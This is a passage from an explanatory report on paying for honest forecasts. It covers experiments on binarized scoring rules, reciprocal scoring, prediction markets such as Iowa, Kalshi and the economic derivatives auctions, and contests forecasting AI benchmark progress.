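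The groups differed in how much else they learned about the payment. One group saw the chance of winning for each urn as they moved a slider. A second group also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. A third group saw no numbers. A fourth saw only the chances they had earned, after each round. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the stated chance.

| What participants saw | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
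|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each urn | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Feedback after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Feedback after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

Participants who knew more about the incentives reported truthfully less often, unless they had the calculator. In the group that saw the chances for each urn, 15% reported the stated chance in every round, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. False reports in the first group leaned towards 50%. Under older rules this was the usual sign of risk aversion, but the binarized rule should remove that motive, and participants' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

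Participants may also have moved their reports towards 50% because the payoffs made this look worthwhile. A participant who knows the chance of red is 80% and reports 70% lowers her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Giving up 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. Some participants reported 50% throughout because it gave a 75% chance of winning with either urn. Another group saw only a stated chance and a list of pairs of winning chances like these, with no mention of beliefs or guesses. Most of them also failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance, and their choices leaned towards the middle.

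Changing to another proper rule would not remove the temptation. Healy shows that under every proper rule, for small changes around an honest report, the gain in the unlikely case is p/(1 − p) times the loss in the likely one, where p is the believed probability of the likely case. The ratio is 4 at a belief of 80% and 99 at a belief of 99%. He also shows that, among rules that pay in chances of a prize, the quadratic rule has the largest guaranteed penalty for small misreports, though the penalty is still slight. Misreporting by 10 percentage points lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is 8 dollars.

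Participants who saw the chances of winning also answered 50% more often on a harder task, in which they had to update their guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was well away from 50%, 11.6% of their answers were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% among participants who saw no numbers.

Danz and colleagues also repeated a 2007 experiment that had found men more confident than women about their rank in an arithmetic contest. They found the gap again when they withheld the payment details from participants, but not when they provided those details.

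Sun (2022) reports in conference slides titled *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a version of which is the price list. Participants spent the same time on the task either way, so they weren't simply trying less hard. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed many such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

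Healy disagrees, based on preliminary experiments. He and Kagel had Ohio State University students answer 11 kinds of question, alone and in pairs. Each pair had to agree on an answer by chat, so the researchers could check the messages for plans to misreport. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 97% of individuals under the binarized rule gave the right probability, compared with 92% of those who saw no payment details. On a question whose answer was 50%, 85% were right under the binarized rule and 94% without payment details. About ten pairs under the binarized rule experimented with the on-screen calculator, mostly on questions they could not answer, and hardly any discussed reporting something other than what they believed.

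Answers of 50% and 60% are already at or near the centre, so these questions are a weak test of the Pittsburgh result, in which answers shifted towards it. But Healy reports that an online version with about 100 American adults in each group did not replicate the result either. He suspects that the slider used in Pittsburgh explains the difference, because people who click on a scale may settle for a rough answer, and his participants typed a number instead. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, has registered a further test in which participants predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery.

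Until someone settles the disagreement, it is risky to assume that participants will report honestly under a binarized rule just because they can see how it works. Withholding the numbers may help in a single session, but the feedback group in Pittsburgh had caught up with the fully informed group by the end of ten rounds, and forecasters paid over months would learn even more.

### Asking for several numbers instead of probabilities

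Unlike the urn experiments, which concern single events, Eyting and Schmidt's study tested continuous quantities, using payoffs linear in the error, with 282 students in Frankfurt. They asked 144 of the students for three point predictions of the same quantity. For the first, guessing too high cost three times as much as guessing too low; for the second, both cost the same; and for the third, guessing too low cost three times as much. Under quantile loss, the best answers are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Our revenue forecaster would say 5.1, 10 and 19.6, without having to think about probabilities.

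The other 138 students divided 100% among four preset intervals and were scored with a quadratic rule. Both groups played for a chance of winning 10 euros. The five tasks included estimating the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in Frankfurt. After their first answers, students received a weak or a strong clue and answered again.

Under a binarized linear payoff, the chance of winning cannot fall below zero, so each prediction starts with an endowment from which the error is deducted until nothing is left. If the endowment is small, a large error lowers the chance of winning no more than a moderate one, so forecasters do best to ignore the tails and keep their answers close to the most likely values. In simulations, Eyting and Schmidt found that this bias nearly disappeared when the endowment covered an error as large as the middle 50% range, which is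 about 14.5 billion dollars for our forecaster.

Before the clues, the two methods were about equally accurate, except that point predictions did worse for the dots. After a strong clue, the point predictions improved more. The difference was clear for the 75% quantile, weaker for the median and not significant for the 25% quantile. The accuracy measure was the quantile loss, which also determined the point-prediction group's pay, so the comparison may slightly favour that group.

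Neither method reliably produced calibrated distributions. Both groups' distributions were too narrow in a task that involved drawing numbered balls from an urn, and too wide in the dice task. Paying people to report their uncertainty honestly does not correct errors in how uncertain they are.

The students then chose whether to buy what amounts to a linear contract at a stated price in credits. Depending on the task, about 50% to 85% of choices agreed with the risk-neutral rule of buying only when the price was below the mean of the distribution the student had just reported. After a strong clue, agreement was 5 to 20 percentage points higher among students who had given point predictions. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the researchers' estimates of the mean, since they had to fit a whole curve to three points.

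The preset intervals also influenced the answers. In a separate test, 45 people saw 225 dots and gave probabilities for intervals that differed between groups. Moving the thresholds up by 50 dots raised the average estimate by about 40. Halving the width of the intervals cut the standard deviation of the reported distributions by about 11 dots, from a baseline of 14. Part of this reduction is an artefact, because the calculation places each interval's probability at its midpoint, which shrinks the spread when intervals are narrower. The shift in the average is harder to attribute to the calculation.

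Students who gave point predictions finished the first round 25% faster and reported feeling less insecure. They filled in three numbers instead of four, which may account for some of the time saved. Because the experiment changed both the form of the question and the payment, it cannot separate the effect of linear payoffs from the effect of asking for plain numbers.

### Does payment improve accuracy at all?

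Experiments that compare paid with unpaid forecasts, or proper scoring rules with improper ones, have given mixed results. Danz and colleagues cite several in which paid reports beat unpaid ones and proper rules beat improper ones. Healy lists a null result from Offerman and Sonnemans (2004), who found that a quadratic score did no better than a flat fee. Armantier and Treich (2013) found that reports varied more without incentives. In an experiment by Nelson and Bessler (1989), reports under a proper and an improper rule were similar at first and differed only in later rounds.

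Healy tested an improper rule, the payment from the first section that is linear in the reported probability. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event has a 60% chance should report 100%, but Healy writes that he couldn't get people to lie. Among more than 30 participants, only one mentioned this strategy in the chat, and that person's partner dismissed it. When participants worked alone, a few more than usual answered 0 or 100.

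This is reassuring about the honesty of newcomers, but it also means that we can learn little from a short session about which rules are safe. Students in the Pittsburgh experiment spent an average of 71 minutes and earned about 20 dollars. Professionals who compete for months over large prizes have more time to find a flaw in the rules and more to gain from it, as the Kaggle winner's search for the best submission illustrates. They may also care about their reputations, which researchers cannot measure in experiments with anonymous students. Laboratory participants usually learn the outcome within minutes, while an expert forecasting technology in 2050 would wait decades to be paid.

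### Paying for predictions of other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay forecasters when the outcome will be known too late or never. The organiser divides people with strong records into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organiser can pay as soon as both groups have answered. The method also allows questions about what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts.

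Forecasters who are paid for agreeing with each other may all settle on an easy answer. Suppose three people must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by deviating alone. Karger and colleagues argue that the easy answers would no longer be stable if everyone knew that at least one member would always do the work. Their argument also assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, which is a strong assumption for a question about the next century.

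An experiment in June 2021 tested the method on questions whose answers would become known, so that its accuracy could be checked. Participants recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, forecast the end-of-month values of ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, by giving five percentiles for each. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in an earlier US government tournament. The control group's prizes were drawn at random.

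The table shows each group's typical error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. The control group's figures are below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise its average error.

| Group | People | Error of the median forecast | Error over all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
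| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both kinds of accuracy prize produced better forecasts than random prizes did. For the median forecast, rewarding people for matching the panel (the reciprocal group) worked about as well as rewarding them for matching outcomes. The difference was not significant (p = 0.40), though this does not prove that the two work equally well. Judged by average rather than typical errors, the reciprocal group improved about a third less than the outcome group, but the margin of error runs from an equal improvement to none at all. Over all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the outcome group.

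The study provides little evidence about calibrated ranges, because the second measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster's percentiles for a temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the outcome is 75. Her penalty is 1,125, whereas answering 80 for all five percentiles would give a penalty of 125. Like the scores discussed earlier that average squared distances over quantiles, this measure favours narrow reports. Giving prizes only to the top five also weakens the reward for honesty. The experiment therefore compared incentives for accuracy with no such incentive, rather than a proper payment with an improper one.

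The superforecasters received $25 each and a chance at prizes, and typically spent more than two hours on the survey, about three times as long as the others. They were not randomly assigned, so the gap between them and the others cannot measure the effect of pay, but it suggests that skill and commitment matter more than the choice between the two kinds of prize.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it pays people for sharing an error. Suppose the revenue forecaster's best estimate is 10 billion, but she expects the other group to say 14 billion because its members all rely on the same optimistic company statement. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 14 billion. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake, and one who weighted the two motives equally would report 12 billion.

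Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in each other. They make a similar argument about private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But the person who finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. And if both groups unknowingly make the same mistake, every member can receive the full payment for a sincere but wrong forecast.

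In their second study, in August 2020, for example, two teams of about a dozen highly rated forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000, close to their 75% quantile. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

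The miss on the pandemic shows that two independent teams can agree closely and still both be far too low. This one miss does not discredit the method, since forecasters paid on real outcomes might have missed by as much. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of 15%.

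## Markets that pay in proportion to an outcome

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for agreeing with one another, so they lose nothing when both groups make the same error. In a market that pays on the actual outcome, anyone who spots such an error can profit by trading against those who make it. Economists have run such markets on US elections since 1988, and banks, exchanges and companies have since tried them on sales, box-office revenue and inflation. Some of these markets used linear contracts, and others used contracts that pay only if the outcome passes a threshold.

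### Three kinds of contract

In *Prediction markets* (2004), the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz sort contracts into three kinds, each revealing a different feature of traders' beliefs. The last column applies each kind to the imaginary revenue forecaster.

| Contract | Terms | What it reveals | Forecaster's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Pays $1 if an event happens, such as revenue above $20 billion | Probability | 24 cents |
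| Index (a linear contract) | Pays $1 per billion dollars of revenue | Mean | $16.50 |
| Spread | Costs $1 and pays $2 if revenue exceeds a cutoff | Median | A cutoff of $10 billion |

In a spread bet, the price stays fixed and traders bid on the cutoff, such as the margin of victory in a football game. An even-money bet is fair to the forecaster only if the cutoff is her median, and other odds correspond to other quantiles. If a bet costs 4 dollars and pays 5 when revenue falls below the cutoff, she would consider it fair at a cutoff of 23.2 billion, her 80% quantile.

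### Whose belief is the price?

The table treats the market as one person, but traders disagree, and the price may not equal the average of their beliefs. In 2004, the economist Charles Manski argued that little theory supported the common practice of reading prices as probabilities. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with conditions under which the practice is sound.

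Suppose a contract pays one dollar if revenue exceeds $10 billion, and it trades at 75 cents. Every trader has the same budget, wants only to maximize her expected payoff and bets everything she has. For each contract, the person betting on "yes" puts in 75 cents and the person betting on "no" puts in 25 cents, so three quarters of the money, and therefore three quarters of the traders, must be on "yes". The price then shows only that 75% of traders think the chance is above 75%.

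Their average belief could be anywhere between 56% and 94%. It would be near 56% if the "yes" traders all believed a little over 75% and the others thought the event impossible. It would be near 94% if the "yes" traders were certain and the others believed a little under 75%.

The gap can disappear if traders dislike risk and therefore limit their bets. Suppose each trader values money by its logarithm, so that doubling her wealth is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. If she has wealth w and believes the chance is q, her best purchase at price p is

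w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales must balance, which happens when p is the average belief weighted by wealth. If someone with 300 dollars believes 50% and someone with 100 dollars believes 90%, the price is 60 cents. With equal wealth it would be 70 cents, the plain average.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz conclude that, in a broad class of models, prices are usually close to traders' mean belief. The gap depends mainly on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs differ.

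The price of a linear contract depends on traders' confidence as well as their wealth. Suppose traders weigh expected profit against the variance of their winnings, and all dislike variance equally. Each then buys in proportion to the gap between her mean and the price, divided by the variance of her forecast. The forecaster has a mean of 16.5 and a standard deviation of 21.6. If the only other trader has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the second trader's mean gets about 19 times as much weight in the price, which settles at 10.3.

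That is a good result if the second trader really does know more. If he is merely overconfident, the worse-calibrated forecast has most of the influence on the price. So when traders are risk-averse, a linear contract can produce a price that mainly reflects a forecast with an unjustifiably narrow range.

### The Iowa vote-share market

The longest record of linear contracts in a forecasting market comes from the University of Iowa. Its first market, in 1988, paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that a presidential candidate won. Later "vote-share" contracts paid one cent per point, so a contract on a candidate who took 44% of the vote paid 44 cents. From 1992 the Iowa Electronic Markets also traded a winner-take-all contract, which paid a dollar if the candidate won the popular vote. As with Hanson's pair of assets, traders could buy a complete set of contracts for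 a dollar and sell the ones they did not want.

The markets were small. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) reports that traders could invest between 5 and 500 dollars, and that the number of active traders ranged from 155 in 1988 to 790 in 2000. In 2000, three quarters of them were men and a fifth lived in Iowa. Unlike a pollster's sample, the traders need not resemble the electorate, because the contract pays them for predicting how everyone else will vote.

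Berg and her co-authors compared the vote-share price with 964 national polls from the five elections between 1988 and 2004. They matched each poll with the market's closing price on the last day of polling, and counted only the split between the two main parties. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average error was 2.65 points for the market and 4.49 for the polls. In the last five days, it was 1.11 for the market and 1.62 for the polls.

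Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept these results but call the comparison unfair. A poll in May measures how people would vote in May, while a market price in May is a forecast of the November result. People who follow elections know that early leads shrink, so a sensible reader would discount the poll before using it as a forecast.

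To do this, they collected almost every national presidential poll since 1952 and estimated, for each of the 200 days before an election, how much of a lead on that day had carried over to the vote. For each election, they used only data from earlier ones. Two hundred days out, less than 40% of a lead carried over, so they would project a candidate polling at 60% to get just under 54% of the vote, before a small correction in favour of the incumbent party. By the eve of the election, about 80% of a lead carried over.

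| Forecast of the vote share, 1988–2004 | Average daily error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Latest poll, unadjusted | 4.46 |
| Iowa vote-share price | 2.41 |
| Latest poll, adjusted | 2.13 |
| Adjusted polls, averaged over a week | 1.7 |

The adjusted polls beat the market on 55% of days, and the weekly average beat it on 63%. In 1996 and 2000, however, the market had a smaller average error than the latest adjusted poll, and five elections are too few to settle which method is better. The market's error is larger here than in the first study partly because that study counted each poll once, which gave more weight to 2004, when polls were plentiful and the market did well.

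Berg and colleagues chose to use raw polls because they wanted evidence that would apply to subjects without decades of past data from which to work out an adjustment, and because they saw no agreement among election forecasters about which adjustment is best. This defence has some force for a new industry's revenue, which has no equivalent of fifty years of polls. But the 74% figure measures the market's advantage over unadjusted polls, so a buyer with a decent statistical model should expect a smaller advantage or none.

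The winner-take-all market did much worse against the same polls. Erikson and Wlezien converted each adjusted poll into a probability of victory, using the past errors of such projections. Over four elections, this probability was closer to the outcome than the market price was on 87% of days. The average error was 0.26 for the polls and 0.41 for the market, while a constant forecast of 50% would have an error of 0.5. More than 90 days before the election, the price stayed near 50 cents however strongly the polls favoured one side.

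Their explanation is that traders expected more surprises than campaigns actually produce. The vote-share price was only slightly less accurate than the adjusted polls, so traders had roughly the right mean but appear to have put too wide a range around it. The vote-share price could not have revealed this mistake. But the evidence that the range was too wide is weaker than the 87% suggests, because the daily prices all refer to the same four outcomes, and a bolder forecast looks better whenever the favourite wins.

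The two contracts also rewarded traders very differently for correcting the price. A trader who bought whichever candidate was underpriced according to the weekly poll average would have earned about 1.4% on vote-share contracts, an average of 0.7 cents on a contract costing about 50 cents. On the maximum stake of $500, that is $7. The equivalent strategy in the winner-take-all market, using daily polls, would have earned 15%. When a quantity varies little, a linear contract pays almost nothing for a small improvement in the forecast unless the trader can hold a large number of contracts.

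### Conditional contracts and film takings

Before the 2004 election, Iowa also tested a conditional version of the linear contract, close to the one Hanson proposes for choosing policies. Each contract paid according to a party's vote share, but only if a named Democrat won the nomination. *Prediction markets* gives an example in which the contract on the Democratic vote share with John Edwards as nominee cost 8.2 cents and the matching Republican contract cost 6.6 cents. Together they paid one dollar if Edwards became the nominee, so their combined price of 14.8 cents implied a 14.8% chance of his nomination. Dividing 8.2 by 14.8 gives an expected Democratic vote share of 55.4% with Edwards as nominee, compared with 50.1% with John Kerry.

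The high estimate for Edwards may not be a good reason for a party that wants to win to nominate him. The estimate is fragile because it divides one small price by another. If the Democratic contract had cost one cent more, the expected share would have been 58.2%. The estimate also may not measure the effect of nominating him. Traders may have thought that Edwards would win the nomination only if he turned out to be unusually popular, in which case the estimate describes that situation and not what would happen if the party simply picked him.

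Uncertainty about a vote share near 50% is roughly symmetrical, so the mean and median are almost the same, and traders who confused the two lost little money. Film takings are a harder test and more like company revenue, since a few films earn far more than the rest. People trade with play money on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, and *Prediction markets* treats the prices as forecasts of opening-weekend takings in millions of dollars. It describes the forecasts for 489 films released between 2000 and 2003 as quite accurate, but does not compare them with other forecasts.

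The lack of real money may not matter much. The survey cites an experiment over the 2003 American football season in which a play-money exchange and a real-money exchange were about equally accurate, and both outperformed all but a dozen of the 3,000 people in an online contest. But participants were forecasting who would win each game, so the experiment did not test whether play money gets people to think hard about rare, large outcomes.

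### Markets inside companies

Companies want to know quantities such as next quarter's sales, and their employees hold scattered information about them, so linear contracts might be useful there. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm. They list several reasons to doubt that such markets work well, including few traders, weak incentives, and participants with biases or ulterior motives.

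According to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), a summary on an economics blog, corporate prediction markets had some biases but still forecast better than the alternative methods. The study covered several types of market, so the overall result is stronger evidence for trading inside firms than for linear contracts in particular.

Earlier tests had similar results. *Prediction markets* reports that an internal market at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's usual process. At Siemens, an internal market correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, even though the firm's planning tools suggested it could finish on time. Each market had only 20 to 60 traders. Employees had little desire to trade, so both firms had to subsidise them with a starting portfolio or matched deposits.

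Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that prices in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares were rising, and that newly hired employees tended to take the optimistic side. They also found that the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other were strongly correlated.

Both patterns weaken the argument that a market averages out individual mistakes, because errors cancel only if they are largely independent. A rising share price or an opinion shared among nearby colleagues affects many traders at once. Accuracy also does not guarantee that a firm will keep its market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that businesses have been slow to use prediction markets in decisions, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the track record of corporate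 markets as mixed.

### Reading a distribution from a row of thresholds

An exchange can get a whole distribution by offering several threshold contracts on the same quantity. Here are the prices that the forecaster and the rival who is certain of 16.49 billion would each consider fair for contracts that pay one dollar.

| Threshold ($bn) | Forecaster (cents) | Rival (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 100 |
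| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 24 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0 |

The difference between two neighbouring prices is the probability that revenue is between the two thresholds. The forecaster gives a 26% chance to the range from 5 to 10 billion (76 minus 50), another 26% to the range from 10 to 20, and 16% to the range from 20 to 40. That leaves 24% below 5 billion and 8% above 40. She and the rival would pay the same for a linear contract, but they disagree about the probability at every threshold.

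As with Hanson's sawtooth assets, a trader can combine the contracts in the row to get the capped linear contract. Someone who bought one contract at each whole number of billions from 1 to 40 would receive one dollar for every full billion of revenue, up to 40 billion.

Markets on a row of thresholds can also pay traders much as the CRPS would. If a market maker moves each price by a fixed amount per share traded, a trader's profit at each threshold is proportional to the improvement she makes in the Brier score. With closely and evenly spaced thresholds, her total profit is roughly proportional to the improvement in the CRPS.

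### The economic derivatives auctions

In October 2002, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank opened a market of this kind in US economic statistics. *Macroeconomic Derivatives* (Gürkaynak and Wolfers, 2007) describes how it worked. For each release, such as the monthly change in employment, traders could buy 10 to 20 options with different thresholds in an auction that usually lasted an hour. The banks pooled the money and divided it among the winners, as racetracks do. This helped in a market with little trading, because someone who bet on high employment did not need someone else to take the other side of that exact bet. Bets on other ranges helped to fund the winnings.

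On the morning of 12 May 2005, for example, traders bet on April's retail sales growth. The prices implied a mean of 0.72%, while the average answer in a survey of professional forecasters was 0.5%. The published figure was 1.07%. The auction prices also implied about a 22% chance of a figure at least that high, so they show how surprising the result was, while the survey average shows only that the forecasters were too low.

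Over 153 releases, the market's mean forecasts had errors about 5.5% smaller than the survey's, relative to the survey's typical error in earlier years. The difference was not statistically significant. The market also had newer information, because the auctions took place on the morning of the release, while the survey could be up to a week old. But when Gürkaynak and Wolfers used both forecasts to predict the outcomes, the survey added nothing useful to the market's forecast.

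*Prediction markets* used the first year of auctions to check whether the ranges had the right width. It compared the average error implied by the prices with the actual average error, calculated from the releases.

| Statistic | Releases | Error implied by prices | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, monthly change (thousands) | 16 | 65.7 | 72.2 |
| Retail sales, monthly change (%) | 12 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
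| Business confidence index | 11 | 1.58 | 1.07 |

The ranges were about right for employment, too narrow for retail sales and too wide for business confidence, though a dozen releases are too few to distinguish poor calibration from luck. Using more data, Gürkaynak and Wolfers judged the markets "remarkably well calibrated" and found little sign that traders' risk aversion had distorted prices.

They also tested a cheap substitute for all these contracts, asking many people for point estimates and treating the spread of their answers as the uncertainty. It worked poorly from one release to the next. The spread measures disagreement, and forecasters who all give the same number may each be very unsure of it.

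### Kalshi and the federal funds rate

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange that opened in 2021, has revived the idea for a wider public. Diercks, Katz and Wright studied its contracts on inflation, unemployment, economic growth and the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026). In July 2025, a contract that paid $1 if the upper end of the Fed's target range was above 4% after the December meeting cost 40 cents, and the contract for above 4.25% cost 22 cents. Because the Fed moves the rate in steps of a quarter point, the 18-cent difference meant that traders gave an 18% chance to an upper end of exactly 4.25%.

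Federal funds futures, which are heavily traded, are also linear contracts on the same interest rate. A contract's value changes by a fixed sum for each hundredth of a point in the average rate over a month, so its price reflects the market's mean forecast. To get probabilities from that price, analysts usually assume that only two outcomes are possible. For the September 2025 meeting, this assumption produced a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 25% chance of no change, which is an average cut of about 0.19 points. But that average also fits a 50% chance of a quarter-point cut, a 12.5% chance of a half-point cut and a 37.5% chance of no change. Kalshi's prices spread the probability over more than two outcomes, and over seven for the October meeting.

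The extra detail did not make the mean more accurate. On the day of a meeting, the futures and the mean of Kalshi's distribution both had an average error of 0.01 percentage points. Kalshi's median and mode had no error, partly because they can land exactly on a quarter-point step, while the mean usually falls between steps if a second outcome has any weight. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference to one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut and Kalshi's traders put more weight on the half-point cut that followed. A buyer can read the likeliest decision from the thresholds, but not from the linear contract.

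For economic statistics, they compared Kalshi with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters. The median of Kalshi's distribution missed annual inflation by 0.063 percentage points on average, while the consensus missed it by 0.081. The difference was barely statistically significant. For unemployment and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the two were about equally accurate.

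They then tested calibration by recording which quantile of the forecast distribution each outcome fell on. The results were close to what calibrated forecasts would produce, but low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than the prices implied. Traders may have paid extra for contracts that pay out in bad times, which is the distortion Hanson warned about. The data begin in 2022, so each test uses a few dozen releases at most.

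Using many threshold contracts causes practical problems that a single linear contract avoids. Trading is spread across the contracts, and those at the extremes may not trade for days. If "above 30" last traded at 12 cents a week ago and "above 20" has since fallen to 10, subtraction gives a probability of −2% for an outcome between 20 and 30. To limit such errors, Diercks and colleagues build the distribution outwards from its most likely value and make prices further out consistent with those nearer the centre.

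Small markets also tend to overprice unlikely outcomes. In July 2003, when the S&P 500 share index stood at 985, the betting exchange TradeSports offered contracts on where it would end the year. *Prediction markets* compares their prices with those of ordinary share options, which implied a 3% chance of a fall below 700. The TradeSports contracts covering that range cost 9 to 15 dollars per 100 dollars of payout. Traders could have profited from the gap, but some of it persisted for most of the summer. A distribution inferred from a small market's prices will therefore tend to have tails that are too fat.

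### Finding traders and settling the contract

Neither form of contract guarantees that people will trade. A US commodity exchange once listed inflation futures, which are linear, but they attracted little volume and failed. The economic derivatives auctions have also closed. People seem most willing to trade on widely discussed events, where many think they know something. *Prediction markets* notes that contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement and on the papacy drew little trade despite the public's interest, because outsiders feared losing to insiders. Contracts on a private company's revenue may have the same problem if its staff can see the figures and others cannot.

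The exchange must also define the outcome precisely. In 1994, Iowa's contracts on the US Senate paid according to the number of seats each party won. The day after the election, Richard Shelby, a Democratic senator, became a Republican. The economic derivatives avoided a similar dispute by paying on the first published figure, regardless of later revisions.

These studies do not cover contracts on AI progress, where such questions would be harder because an AI company may announce an annualized revenue figure, report a different one in its accounts or publish nothing. The form of the contract affects how much a disagreement costs. If one definition puts revenue at 20 billion dollars and another at 21 billion, a linear contract at one dollar per billion pays either 20 or 21 dollars, while a contract with a threshold of 20.5 billion pays either nothing or the full amount.

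## What AI forecasting contests and panels paid for and found

Organisations that want forecasts of AI progress have mostly used contests and panels rather than markets. Five such programmes since 2020 asked for answers ranging from a full probability distribution to a single best estimate, and paid for them in different ways. AI models long ago passed most of the scores that the older programmes asked about, so those results are useful here only for showing how forecasters did under each arrangement.

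### A form that kept forecasts narrow

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters compete for money. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school level upwards.

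*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that each question had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years with more for the later ones. Total prizes across the contest, which also had two questions on computing power, rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Forecasters therefore shared only about $500 per question for the first year's outcomes.

Steinhardt adds that such forecasters typically earn money under a proper scoring rule. Honest forecasts may still not have earned the most here, because dividing a fixed pool can bring back the distortions of prize contests.

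The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% when they answered to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the combined forecasts. AI systems also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in videos and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool them, but the forecasters had given those two outcomes a little more probability.

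The MATH result came from a model announced on the day the question resolved. Without it, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly optimistic. A forecaster who foresaw both possibilities would have wanted a distribution with two humps, one near the current score and one far above it. Hypermind's form did not allow that, and on some questions it also capped the standard deviation.

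Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, described the effect in a comment on Steinhardt's post. He had written "Why is the max SD so low???" in his notes on the MMLU question, and he thought there was a 40% chance that a higher limit would have brought the outcome inside his 90% range. On MATH, he would have given more weight to high scores if the form had let him combine several curves, but he was 90% sure that the outcome of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

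A payment rule cannot reward a forecast that the form does not let the expert enter. If a form had capped the revenue forecaster's log standard deviation at 0.3, the best she could have reported was the narrow distribution from the earlier example, which would have cost her about 50 dollars on average under the CRPS payment. Anyone who later checked her ranges would have called her overconfident, even though she had answered as honestly as the form allowed.

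Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Its members earned a high hourly rate instead of competing for a prize, and they used software that accepted any distribution. A model's 2022 score of 50.3% was already around the 75% quantile of their forecast for 2026. The cap and the prize pool cannot explain the whole miss on MATH, because forecasters with neither constraint also expected much slower progress than occurred.

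### Log scores and prize money on Metaculus

Metaculus lets forecasters combine several curves into one distribution and applies the log score to the result. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site keeps scores within limits in two ways. It adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, on a scale where a flat forecast over the question's whole range has a density of 1. It also limits how certain a forecaster can be, whereas Hypermind limited uncertainty. The density can't rise above about 35, which a bell curve reaches when its standard deviation is about 1.1% of the range.

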